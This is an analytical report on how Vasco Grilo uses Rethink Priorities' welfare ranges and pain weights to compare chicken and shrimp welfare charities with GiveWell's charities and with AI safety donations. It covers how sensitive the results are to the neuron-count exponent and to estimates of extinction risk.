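# Vasco Grilo's use of Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges to rank animal welfare against AI safety

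## What are welfare ranges, and why does Grilo use them?

Vasco Grilo is a quantitative researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He used to donate mostly to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, but later argued that a dollar does more good when spent on helping animals.

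Grilo endorses expected total hedonistic utilitarianism. On this view, pleasure is good, pain is bad, and only conscious experience matters in itself. The best action has the largest total of pleasure minus pain across all beings that can feel, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A shrimp's pain counts as much as an equally intense pain in a person.

Forum readers have challenged Grilo's view that only experience has value. One brought up the experience machine, a thought experiment in which a machine feeds someone a perfect illusion of friends and achievements. Most people would refuse to plug in, so they seem to value something besides how life feels. Grilo answered that this is evidence only against selfish hedonism, since the people left outside the machine have experiences too. Another reader then imagined everyone in a private machine, so that no one is left outside.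 Grilo replied that it is unclear which world would have more total welfare, and that people's distaste for the machines is weak evidence. This reply won't persuade anyone who trusts that distaste. The dispute matters for his rankings because if there are goods beyond experience, they may be mostly human, which would raise the value of a year of human life relative to a year of a hen's.

Someone who accepts the ethic still needs an exchange rate between species to rank a charity for hens against a charity for children. Global health organisations already have a unit for humans, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Averting one DALY saves one year of healthy human life, which is roughly the same as gaining one quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, set out to express changes in animals' lives in the same unit. Its Moral Weight Project, led by the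 philosopher Bob Fischer, ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and covered 11 farmed species.

### The definition and its four assumptions

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a given moment. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project states it as a fraction of the human range, so humans score 1. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* sets the top of the human range well below ecstasy, at the average welfare of an average person in full health, because a DALY is a year at that level.

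Four assumptions turn this quantity into a moral exchange rate:

- Utilitarianism: one ought to maximise expected utility.
- Hedonism: welfare consists wholly of experiences that feel good or bad.
- Valence symmetry: a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity move welfare by equal amounts in opposite directions.
- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

Grilo's ethic already contains most of this, which is one reason the figures suit him so well.

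Rethink Priorities uses a hypothetical example to show how welfare ranges convert animals' welfare gains into DALYs. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, a caged hen's welfare is halfway between neutral and her worst possible state, and a cage-free hen's is a quarter of the way from neutral to that state. Moving a hen out of a cage then improves her welfare by 25% of the negative half of her range. If both species' ranges are symmetric around neutral, that half is 10% the size of the positive half of a human's range, so the gain is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year.

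That result depends partly on the assumption that welfare ranges are symmetric around zero. If humans range from −50 to 50 and the hen from −5 to 5, the reform is worth 0.025. If the hen's range is instead −9 to 1, so that she can suffer far more than she can enjoy, the same reform is worth 0.045. Fischer has defended symmetry as a default adopted out of uncertainty, and has put the largest possible error at a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

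### From traits to numbers

Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so the team looked for traits that ought to accompany it. They began with theories about the function of pleasure and pain, which may be to mark information as urgent, to let an animal compare unlike options on a common scale, or to help it learn. On any of these theories, one might expect the intensity of an animal's feelings to be linked to its capacities for representation, decision-making and emotion. The team therefore searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 behavioural and physiological traits, including parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a previously rewarded response and switch to a different one.

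In Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, each species receives one of five grades on each trait, from "Likely No" (a credence of at most 25% that the species has it) through "Unknown" to "Likely Yes" (above 75%). Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these grades into welfare ranges. A program simulates each animal 10,000 times. For every trait it draws a probability from within the grade's band, say 0.6 for a "Lean Yes", and then tosses a coin with that bias to settle whether the animal has the trait. Traits graded "Unknown" count as absent. Traits that the team was confident about count five times as much as the others. The program adds up the result and compares it with the score of a human, whom it credits with every trait:

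welfare range if sentient = f(animal's score) / f(human's score)

The function f differs from model to model, and the choice matters. An animal with half the human score gets 0.5 if f leaves the score unchanged and 0.125 if f cubes it. The Undiluted Experiences model divides traits tied to feeling by traits tied to cognition, on the idea that an animal unable to reason about its distress has nothing to soften it. That model can place an animal above a human. The team ran eight models based on traits and added a ninth that instead divides the animal's neuron count by the human count. They gave each of the nine an equal probability of being right.

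Before the mixing, the team made two adjustments. First, they gave a 28% chance to the hypothesis that flicker-fusion frequency (roughly, how fast a light must flash before it looks steady) matters for an animal's welfare range, because it may track how much the animal experiences per second. Second, they multiplied by the probability that the animal is sentient, which gives the sentience-adjusted welfare range. For that probability, they took three colleagues' estimates from 2019 and raised or lowered them depending on whether the animal shows more or fewer of the relevant traits than humans show in unconscious processing. The average probability was 0.88 for chickens and 0.08 for silkworms. The sentience work didn't cover shrimp, so the team used the starting estimates for crabs.

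The weakest part of the method is probably that it treats traits as either present or absent. A shrimp that barely manages reversal learning would get the same credit for it as a person. Rethink Priorities concedes this, but says the literature offers few ways to score degrees of a trait without introducing a bias towards humans. It also found that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that the traits they know least about are often the emotional ones. Having so few negative findings could inflate the estimates. The team called this a good objection and thought it might justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%. Counting every "Unknown" as absent already lowers the estimates.

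### The first figures and how to read them

Rethink Priorities published the results on the forum in early 2023. Chickens had a median of 0.332, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.002 to 0.869. Shrimp had a median of 0.031 (0 to 1.149), and silkworms had the lowest median, 0.002 (0 to 0.073).

These intervals are so wide mainly because the nine models disagree. Chickens have about 220 million neurons and humans about 86 billion, a ratio of 0.0026, which is almost exactly the chicken's lower bound. They match because the neuron model has a ninth of the weight (about 11%), so the lowest 5% of the distribution falls inside it. The team told a sceptical commenter that dropping the neuron model would raise the 5th percentile for pigs from 0.005 to 0.20. The top of the pigs' interval, 1.031, comes from the Undiluted Experiences model. For invertebrates, doubt about sentience also lowers the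 bottom of the interval to zero. Duffy notes that the intervals express uncertainty within the method but not about the method itself.

Fischer's team therefore called the published numbers placeholders and put more trust in broad claims than in exact estimates. Assuming hedonism and sentience, they were 65% confident that the welfare ranges of the vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of humans', and 60% confident that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates'.

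Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for chickens, 0.332, compares how intense a chicken's feelings can be at a given moment with how intense a human's can be. Rethink Priorities rejects the inference that one person is worth three chickens, because lives also differ in length. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80. The momentary comparison is the right one for a cage-free campaign, which changes how some hens feel for some time and doesn't trade hens' lives for people's.

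A welfare range estimates how intense an animal's good and bad feelings can be, assuming hedonism, and not how much the animal matters all things considered. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, calls the estimates "something more modest" than moral weights. In a reply to *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a critical forum post, he wrote that people who reject the project's assumptions "definitely shouldn't" use its numbers as moral weights, and that those who think pleasure and pain are only part of welfare should start from the numbers and adjust them. The team estimates that giving up hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds. The size of the cut depends on how much one thinks matters in a human life besides pleasure and pain, and a commenter who raised the experience machine thought the cut could be far larger.

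### What the book changed

Fischer's team reworked the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The basic method stayed the same, but the chapter of "tentative" estimates covers fewer species, with no silkworms or other larvae, and replaces the nine equally weighted models with three. A simple additive model, which counts traits, gets 60% of the weight. A neurophysiological model, which assigns zero to an organism without neurons, gets 30%. An equality model, which assigns any sentient animal the full human range, gets the other 10%. The researchers had left the equality model out in 2023 because critics could accuse them of biasing the results in favour of animals. With it included, an animal that is certainly sentient averages at least 0.1, whatever it scores on the other two models.

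The table compares the two rounds. The first column of means comes from an earlier run of the 2023 simulation, which differs slightly from the run that produced the published medians.

| Animal | Median, 2023 | 5th to 95th percentile, 2023 | Mean, earlier run | Mean, book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
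| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 0.018 | none |

People kept using the older figures. According to a later forum post, *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, almost every animal-welfare post on the site quotes the project's headline numbers. Grilo used them too, until an exchange under his own post, *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025). On 28 July 2025, Fischer wrote there that Rethink Priorities now stands behind "really just what we published in the book". He added that the team was sceptical of the precise values and had long encouraged people to look at orders of magnitude. He also objected to applying the method to ever simpler organisms, a disagreement that grew once Grilo turned to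 nematodes. Grilo answered that he had not known about the change, and asked whether Fischer had told the organisations relying on the forum figures.

### Why medians, and why these numbers at all

Grilo has used the medians of the 2023 welfare range distributions, although someone maximising expected welfare should want the means. Rethink Priorities thought its medians were a better guide to the true means than the means of its simulated distributions, and he tended to agree. The choice makes little difference for chickens, whose mean and median are nearly the same. For shrimp, the mean was more than six times the median, because a minority of the simulations put shrimp level with humans or above them. Using the median implies distrust of those high estimates. That distrust may well be justified, but it is a separate judgement, not a result of the models, and it made shrimp look less important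 than a literal expected-value calculation would have.

Grilo compared the book's mean welfare ranges with the old medians and found the shrimp figure 8.7 times as high. The mean for shrimp rose only from 0.19 to 0.27. He also observed that the book's means and medians differ little, so the choice between them now matters much less.

In the same 2025 post, Grilo recommended being "highly sceptical" of Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges because he thought the scoring put even very simple animals too close to humans. His own preferred value for chickens was by then 0.029, less than a tenth of the published median. He recommended even more scepticism towards unsystematic estimates, which he thought were less likely to reflect the evidence and harder to improve.

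Grilo assumes that an hour of what he calls hurtful pain cancels one hour of a fully happy hen's life, and that the value of a happy hour is proportional to a species' welfare range. At the hen's median welfare range of 0.332, an hour of this pain is therefore equivalent to losing about 20 minutes of healthy human life. The figure is 7 seconds at the 5th percentile, 52 minutes at the 95th, and 24 minutes using the book's mean. At the median, sparing hens about 26,000 hours of this pain, or three years of continuous pain, does as much good as one QALY.

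Only the multiplier in this sum comes from Rethink Priorities. Grilo chose the weight on the pain himself, and it rises steeply with severity. He treats an hour of disabling pain, the next grade up, as being as bad as ten happy hours are good, so the human equivalent becomes 3.3 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the definition he borrows, because in a symmetric welfare range the worst possible hour can cancel only one of the best possible hours.

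## How do the figures for chickens and shrimp favour animal welfare, and how sensitive is the result?

In 2023, Grilo used Rethink Priorities' figure for chickens to estimate how much good a dollar does when spent on a campaign pressing companies to buy slower-growing broilers (chickens raised for meat). He calculated that it does about 1,790 times as much good as a dollar spent on the cheapest way to save a life among the top charities of GiveWell, which looks for the global health programmes that do the most good per dollar.

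### The first calculation for broilers

Grilo took the reach of the campaigns from Saulius Šimčikas's 2019 report *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, which estimated that broiler campaigns affect 15 chicken-years per dollar.

He then estimated how much better the reform makes each of those years. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimates how long chickens spend in four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Grilo took its estimates for conventional and reformed broilers and combined the four grades using his own weights. He counted hurtful pain as 10 times as bad as annoying pain, disabling pain as 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. With these weights, an hour of excruciating pain is as bad as 100,000 hours of hurtful pain.

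For the human side of the scale, he assumed that a waking hour is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad, and that sleep is neutral. Measured against its own species' range, the average conventional broiler came out 7.75 times as far below neutral as the average human is above it. For a reformed broiler the figure was 1.42. The benefit per dollar is the improvement, times the chicken's welfare range, times the chicken-years affected:

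(7.75 − 1.42) × 0.332 × 15 ≈ 31.5 years of human life

GiveWell's cheapest charity saved a life for $3,500. At an African life expectancy of 61.7 years, that is 0.0176 years of life per dollar. Dividing 31.5 by 0.0176 gives about 1,790.

A year of reform for one broiler is therefore worth 2.1 years of human life, even though the chicken's welfare range is only a third of a person's. This is because of the pain weights. The economist Julian Jamison suggested counting disabling pain as 10 times as bad as hurtful pain instead of 100, and with that change the estimate for conventional broilers' lives was slightly better than neutral.

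Grilo also calculated that the two options would tie if a chicken's welfare range were 0.000185, a value he did not think possible. A chicken has about 0.0026 times as many neurons as a human, 14 times the break-even value, so even someone who estimated welfare ranges by neuron count alone would have preferred the broiler campaign on these inputs.

### Why similar inputs gave different answers

In October 2024, the pseudonymous forum writer titotal noticed that three estimates built on nearly the same sources put chicken campaigns at about 1,500, 60 and 35 times the best global health charities. The highest was an updated figure of Grilo's and the other two came from Rethink Priorities. In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, titotal rebuilt the calculation for cage-free campaigns:

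1. Past campaigns moved 42 hens out of cages per dollar. Future ones will probably do worse, because the easiest companies have already agreed, so titotal cut this by 40% to about 25.
2. Each hen avoids pain worth 0.24 DALYs on the chicken's own scale. About four fifths of that is disabling pain.
3. Multiplying by the welfare range of 0.332 gives about 2 DALYs per dollar.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, averts about 0.02 DALYs per dollar, so cage-free campaigns came out about 100 times as effective. When titotal replaced Rethink Priorities' welfare range for chickens, 0.332, with the ratio of chicken to human neurons, cage-free campaigns and the malaria charity were about equally effective. Broiler campaigns were about 10 times as effective as the charity with Rethink Priorities' range and about a tenth as effective with the neuron ratio.

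Part of the disagreement arose because Rethink Priorities assumed a longer lifespan for caged hens than the Welfare Footprint Project did. This spread the same hours of pain over more time, which made life in cages seem less painful. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities called titotal's alternative sensible and could not say whether the original choice was deliberate.

The gap with Grilo came largely from the pain weights. Rethink Priorities had equated a year of disabling pain with 2 to 10 DALYs and a year of excruciating pain with 60 to 150. titotal estimated that Grilo's weights were roughly ten times as high, and a hundred times as high for excruciating pain. The hundredfold estimate is too low, because Grilo's weight of 100,000 for excruciating pain is about 1,000 times the middle of Rethink Priorities' range.

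Grilo replied that Rethink Priorities underestimates how bad severe pain is. Its weights imply that 15 minutes of excruciating pain cancel a day of fully healthy life, while his imply that less than a second does. The Welfare Footprint Project reserves this grade for pain that people normally cannot tolerate for even a few seconds, such as severe burning, and that would make many of them choose to die. Grilo pointed out that his weights still require more than four hours of such pain to cancel 50 healthy years. The fact that many would choose to die gives some support for a high weight, but people in agony are badly placed to weigh up the next 50 years, so their choice is little help in setting the exact number.

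Michael St Jules, another forum writer, also thought that Rethink Priorities' weights were too low if one assumes hedonism. DALY weights come from surveys of people who mostly aren't hedonists and may value a healthy life for reasons other than how it feels. He put a year of disabling pain at 5 DALYs or more, and personally leaned towards about 50.

A month later, Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, cut his weight on disabling pain to a tenth and kept weighting excruciating pain 100,000 times as heavily as hurtful pain. He also accepted the view of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, that an extra dollar achieves about a fifth of Šimčikas's average, which left 3 chicken-years per dollar for broiler campaigns and 10.8 for cage-free ones. Another change raised the estimated benefit. He increased the hours of pain by 50% for conventional systems and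 25% for reformed ones because the published hours leave out many welfare problems, though he guessed the size of the correction.

In these results, broiler campaigns were 168 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and cage-free campaigns were 462 times as cost-effective. The broiler figure had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, even though the welfare range stayed at 0.332.

### Shrimp and the weight of a few minutes

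Grilo's largest multiple is for the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that gives producers electrical stunners so that shrimp lose consciousness before slaughter. His estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project’s Humane Slaughter Initiative* (2024), starts from 15,000 shrimp helped per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* review gives a similar figure of 10,000, with very high uncertainty.

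Grilo assumed that, without stunning, 95% of these shrimp would suffocate in air, spending 30 minutes in disabling pain and about 7.6 minutes in excruciating pain. With his weights, stunning a shrimp is worth 1.37 years of very happy shrimp life. Multiplying by the median welfare range of 0.031 gives 0.0426 DALYs per shrimp, or 639 DALYs per dollar, which is 64,300 times his figure for GiveWell's top charities.

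More than 99.9% of the benefit comes from those 7.6 minutes, a duration nobody has measured. Rethink Priorities had estimated the time in each grade of pain for shrimp killed in ice slurry, and Grilo assumed the same proportions for suffocation. The result depends just as much on the weight given to that pain. When he put Rethink Priorities' pain weights into an earlier version of the estimate, the multiple fell from 43,500 to 49. That still favours shrimp, but a few other changes could eliminate the margin.

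It is also unclear whether stunning helps at all. According to *animal welfare has an evidence problem* (matthes, 2026), only two studies had tested electric shock on the main farmed species, with four to six animals per condition. Both found that some shrimp recover from the shock, and that properly cold slurry quickly suppresses vital signs without a shock. A weak shock followed by suffocation could therefore be worse than suffocation alone.

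The same post gives reasons to doubt the benefit of cage-free reform. On one large American farm, hens in cage-free aviaries died at more than twice the rate of caged hens, often from disease, dehydration or pecking. The Welfare Footprint Project still finds less pain in aviaries, mainly because caged hens cannot behave naturally. It classes frustrated nesting as disabling pain and estimates 323 hours of it per caged hen, against 16 per cage-free hen. If that frustration is a milder grade of pain, much of the benefit disappears, whatever the hen's welfare range.

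Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, thinks rough estimates like these should be discounted heavily, because they usually shrink as people study them further. He would cut weaker estimates by more than a factor of ten even within his own organisation, and perhaps by a factor of 1,000 when comparing across organisations and methods.

Grilo (2024), in *Ambitious Impact's cost-effectiveness estimates suggest the best interventions in animal welfare*, used Ambitious Impact's own estimates, adjusting those for animal charities with Rethink Priorities' median welfare ranges. The animal charities did better on all five statistics he tried, by factors of 2 to 49. The ratio of the averages was 4.6. These leads are far smaller than those in his own estimates, and a tenfold discount would reverse two of the five.

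Grilo objected that such a discount makes sense only for someone already fairly sure that animal charities do much less good. But the noisier the new estimate is, the less sure one has to be. This estimate changes by a factor of 900 depending on the choice of pain weights, so it should not shift even a moderately confident prior very far.

### Do the wide intervals make the ranges useless?

Henry Howard, a forum commenter, argued that the intervals around Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges are so wide that the figures are "almost worthless". One reader answered that animal charities look better than global health charities almost everywhere within those intervals. This is nearly true for chickens. Even at the 5th percentile, a welfare range of 0.002, Grilo's late-2024 figures would make cage-free campaigns almost three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and broiler campaigns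 about as cost-effective as those charities. The reader's claim doesn't hold for shrimp, because their 5th percentile is zero.

Nick Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, thought the figures had some use but put more weight on certainty than Grilo does. He said that if we know almost nothing about an intervention and give it a wide enough interval, most of that interval will lie above the estimate for a well-measured intervention. A commenter offered the analogy that if someone puts your chance of being struck by lightning tomorrow between 0.00001 and 0.5, you shouldn't conclude that it is probably above 1% just because most of the interval is.

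Another reader replied that the expected value is what matters, and Grilo agreed. A small chance that shrimp feel pain intensely can justify helping them when a dollar reaches thousands of them. This reasoning is right if one trusts the probabilities, but they come from giving nine models equal weight, so the expected value is reliable only if that weighting is reasonable.

Grilo also argued that the uncertainty about the median is much narrower than the published interval. This reply is weaker because running a simulation more times gives a more precise estimate of its median but no new information about chickens.

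### Did the researchers' choices favour animals?

In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Laing argued that Rethink Priorities had taken the more animal-friendly option at four points. Most of the team were sympathetic to animals. He also thought that assuming hedonism raised the figures by a factor of 1.5 to 10, giving little weight to neuron counts raised them by 1.5 to 5, and treating a behaviour such as anxiety as evidence of equally intense feeling in a pig and a person raised them by 2 to 10. He estimated that different choices could have made the median ranges 5 to 500 times lower, though he did not claim that any of the choices was wrong.

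Fischer replied that this last question is the one that matters. He said a critic would need a reason to think that neuron counts track the intensity of pain, or a principled way to discount behaviour. He also named choices that lowered the figures for animals, such as giving no credit for senses that humans lack. Laing doubted that any of these would change the results by more than a factor of two.

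Laing's first version had put the effect of neuron counts at a factor of up to 100. Grilo showed that even a fivefold cut to the chicken figure would require giving the neuron model about 81% of the weight, and Laing corrected his numbers. A sceptical model has little effect on a weighted average unless its weight is large. If a model with 20% of the weight assigns chickens zero, the average falls by only a fifth.

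Grilo also applied Laing's original multipliers to his own estimates, using a midpoint that made the welfare ranges about 390 times smaller. He still estimated that chicken campaigns were 3.9 times as effective as GiveWell's top charities, and shrimp stunning 112 times as effective. But he did this before revising his chicken estimates. With the November figures, the same reduction would make cage-free campaigns roughly as effective as GiveWell's charities, and broiler campaigns less than half as effective. The midpoint of Laing's corrected multipliers would make the welfare ranges about 50 times smaller, so cage-free campaigns would be about 9 times as effective as GiveWell's charities and broiler campaigns about 3 times as effective.

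### Neuron counts and the exponent

Neuron counts are the main rival to Rethink Priorities' method. In the project's full report, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver grants that they are measurable and correlate to some extent with cognitive abilities that could matter morally. But Rethink Priorities' summary, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, finds no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare, and recommends using them only as one input among several. One difficulty is that most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

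David Mathers, a philosopher who had briefly worked on the project, said he knew of no philosopher or scientist who holds that more neurons make experiences more intense. Laing answered that hardly anyone outside effective altruism has tried to compare the intensity of pain between species, so the lack of experts holding this view is weak evidence against it. Mathers later added that he had not searched the literature properly.

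By August 2025, Grilo was using a formula that covers both camps:

welfare range = (animal's neurons / human neurons)^n

The neuron exponent, n, sets how quickly an animal's welfare range shrinks as its number of neurons falls. Every animal has the human range if n is 0, and the range is proportional to the number of neurons if n is 1. Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 explains 78.6% of the variance in the estimates in Fischer's book, on a logarithmic scale. At that value, an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range. Grilo's own best guess was 0.5, at which it needs 100 times as many.

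The book's estimates rest mostly on counting traits, and animals with larger nervous systems tend to have more of them, so the good fit at 0.188 does not show that neurons determine welfare. Grilo wanted a simple rule that would smooth out noise and extend to species the book leaves out. He gave no derivation of 0.5.

The table gives benefit per dollar as a multiple of the figure for GiveWell's top charities, counting only the target beneficiaries. The multiples are Grilo's August 2025 estimates, rescaled to each welfare range. They are somewhat lower than his 2024 figures because he had raised his estimate for GiveWell's charities to 0.0123 QALYs per dollar.

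| Welfare range used | Chicken's range | Shrimp's range | Cage-free | Broiler | Shrimp stunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 medians | 0.332 | 0.031 | 373 | 136 | 52,000 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 57 | 21 | 1,700 |
| Exponent 1 | 0.0026 | 0.000001 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.0000066 | 10⁻¹² | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.000002 |

The animals' lead is large at Grilo's preferred exponent but nearly disappears at an exponent of 1. The break-even exponents, also derived, are 1.01 for broiler campaigns, 1.04 for shrimp stunning and 1.18 for cage-free campaigns. Shrimp stunning falls behind cage-free campaigns at a slightly lower exponent, about 0.93. All of these thresholds depend on the heavy weight Grilo gives to excruciating pain, and a smaller weight would lower them, most of all for shrimp.

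In 2025 Grilo considered exponents up to 1 plausible. In a 2026 comment he widened the range to between 0 and 2, and concluded that GiveWell's top charities might help their beneficiaries far more per dollar than cage-free campaigns or shrimp stunning. Another forum user replied that the animal interventions would still do more good per dollar in expectation, because their lead at low exponents is so large. The arithmetic supports this, since a 2% chance that the exponent is 0.5 would be enough to put cage-free campaigns ahead even if they achieved nothing at every other exponent.

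That argument depends on measuring everything in units of human welfare, as the same user acknowledged. Suppose exponents of 0.5 and 2 are equally likely. Cage-free campaigns then do about 28 times as much good as GiveWell's charities on average if human welfare is the fixed unit. If chicken welfare is fixed instead, GiveWell's charities do about 67 times as much good as the campaigns, because the average now includes a case in which a human matters enormously more than a chicken. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of unit, which philosophers call the two-envelopes problem. One reason to fix human welfare is that people know human pain at first hand.

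Grilo himself objected to the probabilities. He compared them to asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the second, twentieth or two-hundredth power of distance and averaging their answers. He wrote that he did not find an exponent of 2 especially plausible, but he knew of no way to check values between 0 and 2, so he did not want to rule any of them out. The same objection applies to the exponent of 0.5 that he had preferred a year earlier.

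## Do the welfare ranges decide the comparison with AI safety?

By June 2024, Grilo had given 78% of his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he wrote that he had grown sceptical of work to prevent human extinction and now thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare. So he looked for someone very worried about AI who would take money now and repay more later, which he could then direct to animal welfare.

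Greg Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within five years, and thought it would then have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million (10⁻⁷) a year over the next ten years. For their bet, Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. In 2024 Grilo chose The Humane League, which runs corporate campaigns for chickens.

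Grilo expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations. He valued chicken campaigns at 15 DALYs per dollar at the time, so he put the benefit at 131,000 DALYs, equivalent to saving about 2,570 lives.

The bet runs to the end of 2027, and we will learn little from its outcome about who is right on the size of the risk. Survival would count against Colbourn's forecast, but someone who put the risk at 2% would also expect everyone to be alive. The terms are also a poor guide to Colbourn's beliefs, because although he thought he had roughly an even chance of never having to pay, he bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger.

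Grilo disagrees with most AI safety donors about both the size of the risk and how much a chicken's welfare counts. The four comparisons below help to separate these disagreements. Three are this report's own calculations from published inputs, and the one covering the next few generations comes mainly from a Rethink Priorities report. All four count only the target beneficiaries.

### Present people, at Grilo's own estimate of the risk

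An extinction risk of 10⁻⁷ a year for ten years adds up to about one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. Grilo counts each death as 51 DALYs, a figure Open Philanthropy derived from GiveWell's valuation of child deaths. Ending all extinction risk for a decade would avert about 408,000 DALYs. Using the 51-DALY figure slightly overstates the benefit of AI safety, because the average person has fewer years left to live than a child.

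The table shows how much spending each alternative would need to do the same amount of good. The titotal figures come from *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, and the last column repeats the calculation for a 1% risk over the decade.

| Alternative | DALYs averted per dollar | Spending to match, Grilo's risk | Spending to match, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken campaigns, Grilo in June 2024 | 15 | $27,200 | $272 million |
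| Cage-free campaigns, titotal | 2.0 | $204,000 | $2 billion |
| Broiler campaigns, titotal | 0.25 | $1.7 million | $17 billion |
| Malaria nets, titotal | 0.02 | $20 million | $204 billion |
| Cage-free campaigns, titotal, with the neuron ratio | 0.017 | $24 million | $240 billion |
| GiveWell's top charities, Grilo | 0.0099 | $41 million | $410 billion |

At Grilo's estimate of extinction risk, AI safety would be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities only if it could eliminate all extinction risk for a decade for less than $41 million. That would pay about 20 researchers $200,000 a year each for the decade. So on his estimate, AI safety is almost certainly less cost-effective than global health, even without animal welfare ranges.

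The risk estimates also differ far more than the welfare ranges do. Replacing Rethink Priorities' welfare range for chickens with the neuron ratio changes titotal's cage-free figure by a factor of about 120. Replacing Grilo's risk estimate with 1% changes every row by a factor of 10,000, and using Colbourn's 50% would change every row by a factor of 500,000.

Grilo's estimate therefore needs a good defence. He started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of 10⁻⁶ a year. He then divided this by ten because humans have tight control over AI development. But no other mammal has built a technology that might wipe it out, so mammal species' survival times are weak evidence about AI. Grilo said he would raise his estimate a lot if AI killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model with inputs grounded in data gave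 a high risk.

Five days after announcing the bet, in a comment under *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), he put the risk at 10⁻⁷ for the whole decade, a tenth of what the bet implied. Using this figure would cut the amounts calculated from his risk estimate to a tenth and leave the order unchanged.

The economist Charles Jones reached a much more favourable conclusion about AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), without giving any weight to future generations. He notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified. This is a good argument for government spending, but it doesn't settle where a donor should give,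 because GiveWell's top charities avert 51 DALYs for about $5,100 on Grilo's figures. A project that saved one life per $10 million would just pass the policymakers' test, but would do about 2,000 times less good per dollar than those charities.

### Present people, at the funders' bar

People who fund work on existential risk usually assume far larger risks than Grilo does. (An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.) Grilo collected estimates of the least a dollar should achieve for such work to deserve funding. The median was a reduction in existential risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, and he assumed that a bar for extinction alone would be similar. Counting only people alive today, this gives:

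2.17 × 10⁻¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 51 ≈ 0.089 DALYs per dollar

AI safety work that just meets the bar is then about nine times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. How it compares with chicken campaigns depends on the welfare range. Grilo estimated in November 2024 that cage-free campaigns avert 4.59 DALYs per dollar and broiler campaigns 1.67, using a welfare range of 0.332 for both. The table rescales those estimates and divides them by 0.089.

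| Chicken's welfare range | Cage-free campaigns relative to AI safety | Broiler campaigns relative to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (mean in Fischer's book) | 62 | 23 |
| 0.332 (2023 median) | 52 | 19 |
| 0.051 (neuron exponent 0.5) | 8 | 2.9 |
| 0.0026 (neuron exponent 1) | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Cage-free campaigns and AI safety tie at a chicken welfare range of about 0.0064, or an exponent of 0.85 on neuron count. The tie comes at an exponent of about 0.68 for broiler campaigns and 0.9 for shrimp stunning. Someone who accepts Grilo's preferred exponent of 0.5 should therefore choose the animal interventions, and someone who thinks welfare ranges are proportional to neuron counts (an exponent of 1) should choose AI safety. AI safety also comes out ahead of the chicken campaigns at 0.002, the 5th percentile of Rethink Priorities' 2023 distribution for chickens.

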